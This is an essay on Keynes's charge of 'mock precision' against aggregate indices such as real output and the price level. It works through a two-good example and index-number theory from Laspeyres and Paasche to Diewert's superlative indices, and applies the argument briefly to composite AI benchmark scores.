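# Mock precision and whether aggregate indices of unlike things can support quantitative analysis

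## What happens when unlike things are added into one number

Mock precision is the appearance of exactness in a calculation whose inputs are vague. The economist John Maynard Keynes (1936), in *The Choice of Units*, applied the phrase to reasoning with total output and the general price level. He thought these quantities were fit for historical description but not for exact causal analysis. Both are aggregate indices, which are single numbers calculated by a stated rule from amounts or scores of several unlike things. Examples include inflation-adjusted gross domestic product, the consumer price index, and the composite scores that people now use to compare AI models. An economy with only two goods is enough to show the difficulty with such indices.

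### Loaves and lamps

Suppose an economy makes only bread and lamps. In year 0 it produces 10 loaves and 10 lamps, which sell for £1 each. By year 1 bread has become scarce and expensive, and lamps plentiful and cheap.

| | Quantity, year 0 | Price, year 0 | Quantity, year 1 | Price, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaves | 10 | £1.00 | 7 | £2.00 |
| Lamps | 10 | £1.00 | 20 | £0.50 |

Suppose bread output falls by 30% and lamp output doubles. Anyone can check both figures by counting, but counting alone doesn't settle whether total output rose or fell.

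Adding up the objects gives 20 in year 0 and 27 in year 1, an increase. If the bread is counted in slices, at twenty to the loaf, the totals are 210 and 160, a decrease. The sum depends on the unit, and nothing about bread makes the loaf a better unit than the slice. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international manual on national accounts, states the general rule that quantities can be added only within a single homogeneous product, whose units are interchangeable. Ten tonnes of coal and twenty tonnes of sugar share a physical unit, but their sum has no economic meaning, and the chapter says the same of adding cars of different quality.

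Money values can be added. A baker's takings are the same whether sales are counted in loaves or slices, because the price per slice is proportionally lower. The usual method is therefore to convert each good to its money value before adding. But prices changed between the two years, so comparing quantities alone requires valuing both years' goods at the same prices, and there are two obvious sets to choose from.

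At year-0 prices, with loaves and lamps both at £1, the year-0 goods (10 loaves and 10 lamps) come to £20 and the year-1 goods (7 loaves and 20 lamps) come to £27. The ratio is 27/20, or 1.35, which is a 35% rise in output. At year-1 prices, with loaves at £2 and lamps at 50p, the year-0 goods come to £25 and the year-1 goods to £24. The ratio is 24/25, or 0.96, which is a 4% fall.

Whether output rose depends on the rate at which bread exchanges for lamps. More data would not help, since nobody has miscounted and the table already holds every price and quantity in this economy. If a loaf is worth *r* lamps, year 1's output divided by year 0's is (7*r* + 20)/(10*r* + 10), which equals 1 when *r* is 10/3. Output therefore rose for anyone who thinks a loaf is worth less than 10/3 lamps, and fell for anyone who thinks it is worth more. A loaf traded for one lamp in year 0 and four in year 1,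 so output rose at year 0 prices and fell at year 1 prices.

The two calculations carry the names of two nineteenth-century German economists, Étienne Laspeyres and Hermann Paasche, whose price indices the IMF's manual on producer prices dates to 1871 and 1874. Write p for a good's price, q for its quantity, a subscript for the year, and Σ for a sum over all goods:

Laspeyres quantity index = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀

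Paasche quantity index = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀

Either formula is also a weighted average of the changes in output, where each good's weight is its share of the value of year 0's goods at the chosen prices. Loaf output changed by a factor of 0.7 and lamp output by a factor of 2. At old prices, bread and lamps had equal shares, so the index is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.35. At new prices, the same goods comprise £20 of bread and £5 of lamps, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the index is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.96. Whatever the weights, the index must lie between the smallest and largest component changes, which here are 0.7 and 2. If both goods had grown by 10%, any choice of weights would have given 10%.

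These numbers are deliberately awkward. *Estimating Methods* (2023), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, gives a milder example. Purchases of apples rise from 10 to 20 and purchases of oranges fall from 30 to 20, while apple prices rise from 20 to 25 cents and orange prices from 10 to 20 cents. The quantity of fruit rises 20% when valued at the old prices and 6% at the new prices. Here both figures are positive, but one growth rate is more than three times the other.

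The Laspeyres figure is higher in both examples, as it usually is. Buyers shift towards goods that have become relatively cheaper, so the fastest-growing goods tend to be those that used to cost more, and the Laspeyres index weights them heavily because it uses the old prices. The United Nations chapter adds that the order can reverse when sellers drive the changes in quantities, since firms shift production towards goods whose prices are rising.

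According to the chapter, neither price version of the formulas is superior when two periods are compared by themselves. One compromise is Irving Fisher's index, the geometric mean of the two, which BEA has used for its headline growth figures since 1996. But a compromise between a 35% rise and a 4% fall is another rule for combining the same numbers, and it needs its own justification.

### Money output and real output

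Money output, the total that buyers paid, went from £20 to £24. That is a rise of 20% and nobody need argue about it. "Real" output is money output divided by a price index, and with the division the argument returns. The price indices mirror the quantity indices, except that the basket of goods now stays fixed while prices change:

Laspeyres price index = Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀ = 25/20 = 1.25

Paasche price index = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁ = 24/27 ≈ 0.89

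Prices rose by 25% if measured with year 0's basket and fell by 11% if measured with year 1's. Dividing £24 by 1.25 gives real output of £19.20, which is the 4% fall again. Dividing £24 by 24/27 gives £27, the 35% rise. Dividing by the Laspeyres price index therefore yields the Paasche quantity index, and dividing by the Paasche price index yields the Laspeyres quantity index. Only these pairs multiply to the known change in money value (1.25 × 0.96 = 1.20), whereas the two Laspeyres indices together would imply a rise of 69%. Disputes about growth and inflation are therefore the same dispute here, about how to split the 20% rise in money value between prices and quantities.

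National accountants rely mostly on this division, which they call deflation, because their sources usually report sales in money rather than units. It causes no problem for a single good, since the number of apples in BEA's example doubles whichever year's price one uses. For fruit in general, BEA points out, nobody can observe the price change or the quantity change directly, and separating them becomes "an analytic process". A figure for real output is therefore hypothetical. The £27 is what year 1's goods would have fetched at year 0's prices.

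Even counting lamps means assuming that a lamp in year 1 is the same as a lamp in year 0. Suppose the new ones give 50% more light, and that light is what people buy lamps for. Then 20 new lamps amount to 30 old ones, and an old lamp's worth of light costs 33p. At year-1 prices, the total is now £24 in year 1 against £23.33 in year 0, so the 4% fall becomes a 3% rise. Statistical agencies routinely make such adjustments, for instance by estimating from market data how much buyers pay for each feature of a computer, and BEA grants that no method is perfect in every situation.

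The hypothetical question gets stranger over long periods, and the United Nations chapter advises against valuing a decade of output at the first year's prices. It recommends chaining, which means comparing each year with the one before, using updated weights, and multiplying the yearly ratios together. Chaining considerably narrows the gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices when prices drift steadily in one direction, but it can widen the gap when prices swing back and forth. The components of a chained total also no longer add up to the total, so BEA includes a "residual" line in its tables to show the difference.

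### Which arithmetic a scale allows

Weights are one source of trouble, and the scale of the finished number is another, because one can always add, subtract and divide numbers, whether or not the results correspond to anything. A British committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without agreeing, when the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed sorting scales by how their numbers could be changed without losing information. One of his four types covers numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts. The other three matter here, and temperature can illustrate them all.

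Someone without a thermometer puts a hand into three baths and numbers them 1, 2 and 3, from coldest to hottest. They could just as well have used 1, 10 and 11, because only the order of the numbers has meaning. A scale like this is called ordinal.

Celsius is an interval scale, so differences are meaningful too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and converting to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5, add 32) turns both into steps of 18 degrees. The conversion does not preserve ratios, because each scale's zero was chosen for convenience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, so the ratio is no longer two. Kelvin starts from absolute zero, where the temperatures are about 333 and 303 and the hotter object is hotter by about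 a tenth. Kelvin is therefore a ratio scale, which means that ratios are meaningful and only a change in the size of the unit preserves them.

A ranking needs only order, but a claim about rates of change, such as that something improved faster this year than last, needs equal intervals. Readings of 1, 2 and 3 look like steady progress. Squaring them preserves their order, so 1, 4 and 9 are equally valid on an ordinal scale, and those look like acceleration. Percentage changes need meaningful ratios, which require a true zero. A bath that warms from 10 to 20 °C has warmed by 100% in Celsius, 36% in Fahrenheit and 3.5% in kelvins, and only the kelvin figure is meaningful because only that scale has a true zero. Elasticities, which economists use a great deal, measure the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another, so any fault in the percentages carries over to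 them.

Statisticians have argued over this scheme almost since it appeared. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its revival as a guide for designing statistical software. Stevens himself was fairly relaxed about breaking its rules. He observed that psychologists averaged ordinal scores all the time, that the practice often led to fruitful results, and that outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose. Still, it seems hard to deny that a conclusion is about the numbering if it changes when someone renumbers the scale without losing any information.

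The index of loaves and lamps passes that test. Zero output is a true zero, and once someone has fixed the weights, a 35% rise is the same whether prices are in pounds or pence. Its only problem is the weights, while other indices also have a problem with their scale.

### Composite scores for AI models

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of skills and no longer separates the best models once they get nearly everything right, so several organisations publish composite scores. One way to make a composite is to take an average with chosen weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an Intelligence Index of nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). In a snapshot that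 Sebastian Raschka reproduces, the model Mistral Large 4 has category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 and a total of 26.0. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, rests on the assumption that each AI model has a single level of capability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty, and the fitting procedure finds the levels that best reproduce the recorded scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and applies it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test, provided that other models' results link the tests they did take. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a fitted score, the Progress Index, for comparing models released years apart.

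With other weights, Mistral Large 4's total could lie anywhere between 13.0 and 40.6. The ECI has no openly chosen weights like these, but its zero and its unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI scaled it so that two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. It warns that a score means nothing by itself, although equal differences should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet people want to use such scores as they already use figures for national output. A journalist reports who is ahead, a forecaster measures how fast scores are rising and extends the trend, and an economist may go further and enter the index in an equation as the cause of something else. Each of these uses requires stronger assumptions about the number than the one before. Which of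 them are legitimate, and what must be true of the weights and the scale to make them so?

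## Keynes's argument that real output and the price level are not quantities

Keynes rejected economists' use of such numbers, though he accepted journalists' use of them. He gave his reasons in *The Choice of Units*, the fourth chapter of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, his book on what determines employment in a whole economy. He described the chapter as a digression, but he also listed the choice of units among the three perplexities that had most impeded his writing, alongside the role of expectations and the definition of income. A theory of the whole economy needs some way to state how much economic activity there is, and the usual terms for this seemed to him not to refer to any definite amount.

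### Output, capital and prices

Keynes's teacher Alfred Marshall and Marshall's successor at Cambridge, A. C. Pigou, used the term "national dividend" for roughly what statisticians now call real net national income. This is the volume of goods and services, rather than their money value, after an allowance for equipment that wore out during the year. Keynes objected to building a quantitative science on this volume because a community's output is a "non-homogeneous complex" that nobody can strictly measure except in certain special cases.

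Keynes's example of a special case is a pair of outputs that contain every item in the same proportions, which real economies hardly ever produce. In the bread-and-lamp economy, this is the case where both goods grow by 10% and the choice of weights makes no difference. The second collection is simply 1.1 copies of the first, so the first can serve as the unit. *Sraffa versus Keynes on the Method of Economics* (Carabelli 2018) quotes private notes from the 1920s in which Keynes's Cambridge colleague Piero Sraffa made the same point, that nobody needs a common standard if all the quantities vary in one proportion.

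Subtracting worn-out equipment adds a further difficulty. Suppose the bakers own ten ovens and a manufacturer brings out a model that bakes twice as fast. The old ovens are physically unchanged and bake as many loaves as before, but they would now sell for less. Pigou wanted to deduct such obsolescence if it was "normal", meaning regular enough for people to foresee at least in broad terms. Keynes replied that since Pigou was not deducting a sum of money, he had to assume a change in physical quantity where no physical change had happened, and so was "covertly introducing changes in value". Suppose the bakers then scrap two old ovens and buy one of the new ones. They have one oven fewer and the same baking capacity, and the money value of their equipment may have risen or fallen. Pigou had no satisfactory formula for comparing new equipment with old when the technique had changed, and Keynes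 was confident that the problem had no solution.

Keynes agreed with Pigou that net output was the right concept for economic analysis, but he wrote that nobody could define it precisely without a satisfactory system of units. Magnani (2019) writes in *Keynes Between the Classics and Sraffa* that Pigou eventually conceded that, except in special cases, one can compare two collections of different goods only by valuing them on a common basis. Magnani adds that Keynes's own definition of income does not solve the problem of capital either, since Keynes avoids it by taking the stock of equipment as fixed over a short period.

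Keynes gives the price level only one sentence, evidently because he thought his readers needed no persuading. He calls its vagueness well known and unavoidable, and concludes that the concept is unsatisfactory for a causal analysis, "which ought to be exact". Each index formula gives a precise answer, but it is unclear which answer is *the* change in the price level. In the bread-and-lamp economy, prices rose by 25% or fell by 11%, depending on the formula.

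### Vague, and also unnecessary

Besides charging that the aggregates are vague, Keynes claims that a causal theory can do without them. He calls the puzzles about them "conundrums" and "purely theoretical", because they never trouble anyone making a business decision, and because the sequence of economic events is clear-cut even if the aggregates are indeterminate. A baker deciding whether to light another oven looks at the price of bread, the wages of bakers and the orders he expects. He would bake the same number of loaves even if nobody could tell him whether the nation's real output rose last year. If every such decision is definite, and the decisions together make up the course of events, then total real output is not one of the causes of those events.

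This argument depends on a factual premise about what people in business pay attention to, and there are exceptions. A firm whose wage agreement follows a cost-of-living index takes a price level into account in its decisions. A defender of Keynes could reply that the wages follow the published figure, which is definite whatever it measures.

The two claims are independent. Theorists might still have no need of the aggregates even if somebody found a way to remove the vagueness. But the vagueness would become a serious obstacle if some causal question, most obviously one about growth over several decades, required total output or total capital. Ferguson (2013), in *Lectures on John Maynard Keynes' General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, suggests that Keynes largely avoids this difficulty by concentrating on the short run. Much of the *General Theory* is about investment, yet because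 Keynes holds equipment fixed, he never has to work out how investment adds to the total stock of it.

Keynes accepted the use of net output and the price level to satisfy historical or social curiosity, which does not require perfect precision. He compared saying that net output is higher and the price level lower than ten years ago to saying that Queen Victoria was a better queen than Elizabeth I but not a happier woman. Such statements are meaningful and interesting, and they can be valid within limits, but they depend on a broad element of judgement. A historian can support them with evidence, and another might weigh the same evidence differently without making a mistake. Keynes considered them unsuitable for the differential calculus. Calculating how fast output rises as employment rises requires a size for each small change in output, and the comparison of the two queens contains no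 such sizes. He used the term "mock precision" for calculations based on such concepts.

Keynes adds that causal analysis requires perfect precision even if our knowledge of the actual values is incomplete or inexact. A theorist with rough data still needs exact concepts, because a quantity that nobody has measured well differs from one that does not exist. Nobody knows exactly how many hours people in Britain worked last week, but the number exists. A theorist can call it *N* and reason about what follows when *N* rises, and a better survey would bring the estimate closer to the true number. In the bread-and-lamp economy, no survey could settle whether output fell by 4% or rose by 35%, so a symbol for real output would stand for whichever figure the writer had picked. Carabelli finds the same distinction in Sraffa, who allowed statisticians approximate measures but held that any imperfection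 in a theory's own measures invalidates the theory.

### Money and hours of labour

Keynes proposed to make do with two units when writing about the economy as a whole. One is money, which is homogeneous as it stands. The other is employment, which he thought one could make homogeneous by counting skilled hours in proportion to their pay. An hour of ordinary labour is one labour-unit, and an hour of special labour at double the ordinary rate is two. The wage-unit is the money wage of one labour-unit. If *E* is the total wage and salary bill, *W* the wage-unit and *N* the quantity of employment, then

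E = N × W

Suppose that in year 1 the ordinary wage is 50p an hour, and the bakery employs 12 hours of ordinary labour and 2 hours of a master baker at £1 an hour. The master baker's hours count double, so *N* is 16 and the wage bill is £8. Ferguson points out that the equation really works in the other direction, with *N* found by dividing the known wage bill by the known ordinary wage. *N* can therefore exceed the number of hours actually worked, which here is 14. Dividing any sum of money by the ordinary wage converts it into wage-units, so the £24 that buyers spent in year 1 is 48 wage-units, enough to hire 48 hours of ordinary labour. Keynes thus measures an income by how much ordinary labour it could buy, whereas statisticians who deflate by a consumer price index measure it by how many baskets of goods it could buy.

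The method assumes that relative pay is more or less stable. It also has to deal with workers who earn the same but are not equally good at a particular job. If a growing firm has to hire people less suited to its work at the same wage, Keynes still counts their labour in full and treats the firm's equipment as less and less adapted to the labour available. The difference then shows up as a faster fall in the return from the equipment. In the extreme case, where specialists cannot replace one another at all, output from that equipment stops rising once the last suitable specialist has a job. Critics have objected that hours weighted by pay are themselves an index of unlike things.

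With these units Keynes rebuilds the supply side of the economy. For each industry *r*, the aggregate supply function links employment to the proceeds that would make it worthwhile for firms to offer it:

Zᵣ = φᵣ(Nᵣ)

Here Zᵣ is the money that firms must expect to receive, net of user cost, if they are to employ Nᵣ labour-units. User cost (Uᵣ) is roughly what firms sacrifice by using their equipment now instead of keeping it for later, together with what they buy from other firms. An industry with a homogeneous product also has an output that one can count, Oᵣ = ψᵣ(Nᵣ), and so the ordinary supply price follows:

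p = (Zᵣ + Uᵣ) / Oᵣ

In the first printing Keynes left user cost out of this equation. Hugh Townshend, a former student who worked at the Post Office, wrote to him that the symbols did not match his earlier definitions, and Keynes corrected the second printing.

Suppose the bakery's net proceeds are £12 and the extra wear on its ovens is £2. With 7 loaves, the price is £14/7, or £2 a loaf, as in the original table. Suppose the lamp works employs 14 labour-units and has net proceeds of £9, with £1 of wear. With 20 lamps, the price is £10/20, or 50p a lamp. Across the two industries, employment is 16 + 14 = 30 labour-units and net proceeds are £12 + £9 = £21. Adding 7 loaves to 20 lamps, however, does not give a meaningful total, because ΣOᵣ, in Keynes's words, "is not a numerical quantity". Each industry's output helps to determine its own price but does not enter the totals for employment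 and proceeds.

If we also assume that any given level of total employment always divides between industries in the same way, then each Nᵣ depends only on *N*, and one function can describe the supply side of the whole economy. Keynes acknowledged in a footnote that this might fail. A rise in consumer demand might involve a different aggregate supply function from an equal rise in investment demand, because the extra money would go to different industries. He treated this as a detail, but it seems more important, since it makes the shape of the function depend on the make-up of output, which he had kept out of his units.

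Bradford and Harcourt (1997), in *Units and definitions*, noticed that Keynes's chapter on units also doesn't discuss time, even though later in the book he calls labour the only physical unit he needs apart from units of money and of time. They concluded that he applied the chapter's reasoning to time systematically only after the book was published. Carabelli and Cedrini, in *This Time Is… Complex. Keynes on Time*, report this point but partly disagree, because in the next chapter Keynes defines a "day" as the shortest interval after which a firm can revise how much employment to offer. Keynes had worried about how to measure time. As an undergraduate in 1903 he argued that every measure of time is a convention, and that one could choose to treat the beats of the King's pulse as equal seconds. In January 1937 he told the Swedish economist Bertil Ohlin that he had scrapped many draft chapters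 of an earlier version of his theory because he could not establish a definite unit of time. Production periods differed in length and overlapped, so there was no total result at any date to compare with a total expectation from an earlier date.

### What employment can stand for

For occasions when he wanted to say that output had increased, Keynes proposed employment as a stand-in. With given equipment, he wrote, employment and output are "presumed to increase and decrease together, though not in a definite numerical proportion". In the terms that Stevens introduced ten years later, employment has a ratio scale, but as an index of output it is only ordinal. A 10% rise in labour-units therefore means that output has risen, but not necessarily by 10%. Keynes expected a smaller rise, since returns diminish as firms work the same equipment harder.

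Even if total output is not a quantity, Keynes can say that it rose when the output of every good rose. In the bread-and-lamp economy, if employment rises in both industries and the equipment stays the same, both outputs rise. Any weights will then show an increase, although nobody can say by how much. But suppose the bakery loses 3 labour-units while the lamp works gains 6. Total employment has risen but bread output has fallen, so whether output as a whole rose depends on what a loaf is worth in lamps. Keynes's presumption that output rises with employment therefore needs the same assumption as the aggregate supply function, that employment in the various industries moves together.

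Using employment to stand in for output also requires fixed equipment. With faster ovens, the bakers could turn out more loaves in fewer hours, so employment would fall while output rose. Keynes accepted this restriction. He argued that one can predict how firms will respond to a change in demand without comparing today's output with that of another country or decade, where different workers use different equipment. Employment therefore works as an index of output only over periods short enough for the stock of equipment to stay much the same, and Keynes left long-run comparisons to historians. Ferguson calls employment a noisy index even within those limits. Magnani more sharply criticizes Keynes for relying on a "general presumption" in a chapter where he demands exactness of everyone else ("so much for the formal precision!"). Keynes, however, uses the presumption for description and rough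 comparison, and states his causal argument in money and labour-units.

### Whether Hayek was the target

Marginal Revolution's 2008 blog post *Keynes's General Theory, chapter four, The Choice of Units* offers a different account of Keynes's aim. It identifies a tiny footnote citing Friedrich Hayek as the key to the chapter. Hayek belonged to the Austrian school, whose members see capital as a structure of unlike goods that have to fit together, and he explained slumps by a disorder in that structure. On this reading, Keynes's real aim was to show that he could analyse total demand without analysing the structure of capital.

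When Hayek reviewed Keynes's *Treatise on Money* in 1931, he complained that its "quantity of capital" made no sense once new kinds of equipment replaced old ones. Keynes answered that the price level raised the same problem, and that the problem arose in every monetary theory. Ferguson, who quotes the exchange, infers that Keynes had changed his mind by 1936. The paragraph on capital does read as if he had accepted Hayek's objection and then arranged his theory so that the objection did not affect it.

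But the opponents Keynes names in the chapter are Marshall and Pigou, and, as a reader commented on the post, he cites Hayek in the footnote as an ally against Pigou. The dates also make the Austrian reading less likely. The article cited in the footnote is from August 1935, but Hirai (2013), in *The Proofing Process of the General Theory (1)*, finds that a typescript from summer 1934 already contained the chapter in nearly its final form, apart from the closing passage on supply, so the footnote must have been added late. Capital theory also would not explain Keynes's complaint about the price level, which was much older than his quarrel with Hayek.

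Carabelli even says that the chapter's approach to such magnitudes contains nothing new, and lists five earlier writings in which Keynes had considered them. The earliest are papers he wrote for Marshall in 1905, at 22. Raffaelli, in *Keynes's 1905 Exercise Papers with Marshall's Annotations*, records that Keynes wrote a supplementary answer in response to Marshall's comments on his answer about index numbers, and later moved both answers into his material for a prize essay of 1909. Carabelli and Ferguson are probably both right. Keynes had doubted for thirty years that these magnitudes could be measured, but in 1931 he was still defending their use in theory.

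### Magnitudes without numbers

Keynes's doubts drew on a general idea from his work on probability, which began as a fellowship dissertation in 1907 and became *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He thought that many probabilities have no numerical value, whereas most writers on the subject assumed that every probability has one, even if we cannot always find it. For example, certain marks in a picture make it more probable that a particular artist painted it, but not two or three times more probable. He compared probability to similarity. One thing can be more like a second than it is like a third, but it seldom makes sense to say that it is twice as similar.

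Keynes thought that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. He imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. The first set has more experiments, the second varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third supports a generalisation that is wider in scope. He saw no way to say which generalisation is the most probable, but he did not think they were equally probable either. Similarly, a walker who sees a high barometer and black clouds may have no rational ground for calling rain more likely than not, less likely, or as likely as not, and may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

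Outputs of bread and lamps can be compared in similar ways. Compared with 10 loaves and 10 lamps, an output of 12 of each is larger by exactly a fifth. An output of 11 loaves and 15 lamps is also larger, but the increase can only be placed between 10% and 50%. An output of 7 loaves and 20 lamps is not larger, smaller or equal until someone sets a rate of exchange between the two goods. Stevens's ordinal scale assumes that everything can be put in order, but on Keynes's view economic aggregates cannot always be ordered.

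The fact that people put numbers on such things, and even make money by it, does not show that there are quantities behind the numbers. Keynes considered the underwriters at Lloyd's, who would quote a rate for nearly any risk. In August 1912 they charged 60% to insure against Woodrow Wilson's winning the American presidency, 30% against Taft's and 20% against Roosevelt's. A broker who insured equal amounts against all three would collect 110 for every 100 he paid out, whoever won. The rates were therefore profitable even if they did not measure any candidate's chances, and Keynes concluded that the practice weakened the case for numerical probabilities.

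Physics was a harder case for Keynes, since physicists also measure things that have no natural units. In the dissertation, which Carabelli quotes, he observed that values can form a continuous order even when it makes no sense to call one twice another. Physicists deal with this by choosing another quantity to represent the one that interests them, and the intervals they regard as equal depend on that choice. He accepted this method for physics but not for probability. He explains most clearly why he thought economic aggregates could not be measured exactly in the *Treatise on Money* of 1930, where he describes them as varying in several incommensurable directions at once. He wrote that we cannot weigh the satisfactions of Pharaoh's slaves against those of Fifth Avenue's motor cars, and so cannot say exactly how much more or less a rich man's income buys in one age than in the other.

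Keynes's 1909 essay, which won the Adam Smith Prize, applies this way of thinking to index numbers. Carabelli and Cedrini describe how he distinguished definite economic quantities that we cannot measure because we lack data from quantities that are inherently unmeasurable, and put the general price level in the second group. He still allowed that such things can sometimes be compared. He thought there might always be a determinate answer to which of two distributions of goods brings more well-being, but he denied that one could reach it by measuring each person's share and adding up: "There is an aggregate of utilities, we may say, but not a sum."

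In the same essay, Keynes criticized the search for a better formula. The statistician Correa Moylan Walsh had examined index numbers at great length, believing that general exchange value must be a numerical quantity and that enough ingenuity would therefore eventually yield an absolute measure of it. Keynes granted that so thorough a search would have found a perfect measure if one existed, but he called trying one formula after another "barren, if the object of search has no real existence."

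## When an aggregate is exact according to index theory

Several economists answered Keynes by stating conditions under which a collection of unlike goods, such as total output, has a definite size. They argued that when these conditions nearly hold, one can work out how large the error might be. Keynes had already accepted some of these conditions.

### Goods that behave as one good

Wassily Leontief raised the same difficulty as Keynes in the same year, in *Composite Commodities and the Problem of Index Numbers* (1936). He observed that a term like "real wage" causes no trouble in loose description, but that the formulas of monetary theory treat a composite of many goods as if it had a measurable quantity and price, like a single good.

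In what economists call the Leontief case, the goods in a group always come in fixed proportions. If people always use one loaf with one lamp, the number of pairs measures both, whatever happens to prices. Keynes had allowed this special case.

The other case fixes relative prices and lets the quantities vary. Hicks showed in *Value and Capital* (1939) that a group of goods can be treated as a single commodity as long as their relative prices stay the same. Suppose a loaf always trades for two lamps. Any basket is then worth a definite number of lamps. Ten of each are worth 30 lamps, and the second year's 7 loaves and 20 lamps are worth 34, a rise of 13.3%. A household choosing between these goods and train travel only has to decide how much to spend on the group, because it will divide that sum between bread and lamps as suits it best. Demand for the group therefore follows the same laws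 as demand for a single good, even if the mix of goods keeps changing. *Wassily Leontief* (2020), a profile in the BEA's journal, Survey of Current Business, credits Leontief as well as Hicks with this result.

Relative prices never stay exactly fixed, but small changes cause little error. If the price of a loaf drifts between 1.9 and 2.1 lamps, the rise in output is between 11.9% and 14.8%. The range in the original example, −4% to +35%, is so wide because the price of a loaf went from one lamp to four.

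Hicks applied the same principle to labour. He wrote that it is legitimate to treat all labour as homogeneous where changes in relative wages can be neglected. Keynes's labour-unit rests on the same assumption, so Keynes was already using a composite commodity. It is hard to see how he could reject the method in principle. He could only make the empirical claim that relative wages are steadier than the relative prices of goods.

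### The cost of an unchanged standard of living

If neither proportions nor relative prices are fixed, the theory has to hold something else constant. In 1924 the Russian economist A. A. Konüs chose the household's standard of living. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, sets out the theory that grew from this. It starts with a single household that has consistent preferences, keeps them from one year to the next, and satisfies them as cheaply as it can. The expenditure function C(u, p) is the least money the household needs to reach the standard of living u at prices p. The Konüs index is the ratio of the cost of one standard at two sets of prices:

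P(u) = C(u, p₁) / C(u, p₀)

Nobody can observe C directly, but a household's purchases put limits on it. The bread-and-lamp economy can be treated as one household, which spent £20 in year 0. Its old basket would cost £25 at year-1 prices. With £25 it could live as well as before, and it might need less if it bought fewer of the expensive loaves and more of the cheap lamps. The cost of its old standard therefore rose by at most 25%, which is the Laspeyres figure. In year 1 it spent £24 on goods that would have cost £27 at year-0 prices, so it could have reached its new standard in year 0 for £27 or less. The cost of the new standard therefore fell by at most 11%, which is the Paasche figure.

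These limits apply to two different numbers, because the cost of living poorly and the cost of living well can rise at different rates. *Chain Indices of the Cost of Living and the Path-Dependence Problem* (Oulton 2007) compares a poor household that spends 60% of its budget on food with a modern British one that spends 15%. If food prices rise by 20%, the poor household needs nearly 12% more income to live as before, and the modern one needs 3% at most. Konüs proved that the cost-of-living index lies between the Paasche and Laspeyres indices for some standard of living between the old and the new, but his proof does not identify that standard.

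The dependence on u disappears if preferences are homothetic, which means that budget shares do not change with income at given prices. A household with twice the income then buys twice as much of everything, and twice the standard of living costs twice as much. The expenditure function splits into two factors, C(u, p) = u × c(p), and u cancels from the index:

P = c(p₁) / c(p₀)

The converse also holds. When the price of bread rises by 1%, the cost of any given standard of living rises by 1% times bread's share of spending at that standard. This rise is the same at every standard only if bread's share is the same for rich and poor. Diewert credits this part of the theory to Ronald Shephard and to Samuelson and Swamy's *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (1974).

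Homothetic preferences supply what Keynes said was missing. Total spending equals c(p) multiplied by f(q), where the price level c depends only on prices and the quantity level f only on goods. The ratio f(q₁)/f(q₀) is the number of copies of the old basket that the household would find as good as its new one. If the old basket held 10 loaves and 10 lamps, and the household finds its new basket of 7 loaves and 20 lamps as good as 12 of each, the quantity has risen by 20%.

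With homothetic preferences, both limits apply to the same index, so the true change in quantity must lie between the Paasche figure of 0.96 and the Laspeyres figure of 1.35. That range includes both a fall and a rise. The year-1 basket would have cost £27 in year 0, when the household had £20, and the year-0 basket would have cost £25 in year 1, when it had £24. Because the household could not afford the other year's basket in either year, we cannot tell from its purchases which one it prefers.

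### Why the modern formulas nearly agree

Further progress requires further assumptions about tastes. For the bread-and-lamp economy, the Fisher index is √(1.35 × 0.96) ≈ 1.138, a rise of 13.8%. The Törnqvist index raises each good's growth factor to the power of its average share of spending over the two years. Bread had 1/2 of spending and then 7/12, which averages to about 0.542, and lamps have the remaining 0.458:

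0.7^0.542 × 2^0.458 ≈ 1.133

That is a rise of 13.3%. Laspeyres and Paasche differ by 39 percentage points, and these two differ by half a point.

*Exact and superlative index numbers* (Diewert 1976) gives a reason to trust such formulas. An index is exact for a type of preferences if it gives the true change in quantity for any household with those preferences. A mathematical form for preferences is flexible if it has enough free parameters to closely match any smooth homothetic preferences near a given basket, including the rate at which a household becomes less willing to give up bread as bread gets scarcer. Diewert called an index superlative if it is exact for a flexible form. Irving Fisher had used the word in 1922 for formulas whose results were close to those of his own formula.

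The Fisher index is exact for preferences of this form, where x is the number of loaves and y the number of lamps:

f(x, y) = √(ax² + 2bxy + cy²)

A household that spends its money as well as it can must value one more loaf at one lamp in year 0 and at four lamps in year 1, since otherwise it would have bought something different. Apart from the overall scale, only one choice of a, b and c fits both facts:

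f(x, y) = √(146xy − 8x² − 8y²)

This gives √13,000 for the year-0 basket and √16,848 for the year-1 basket. Their ratio is 1.138, which equals the Fisher index. Diewert proved that the two always match for an optimising household, because the prices it faces are proportional to the slopes of f. If one substitutes the slopes for the prices and multiplies the Laspeyres index by the Paasche index, the terms that mix the two years cancel and leave f(q₁)²/f(q₀)². Statisticians therefore never need to estimate the parameters of f, which would number more than 200,000 for the roughly 650 items in Britain's Retail Prices Index.

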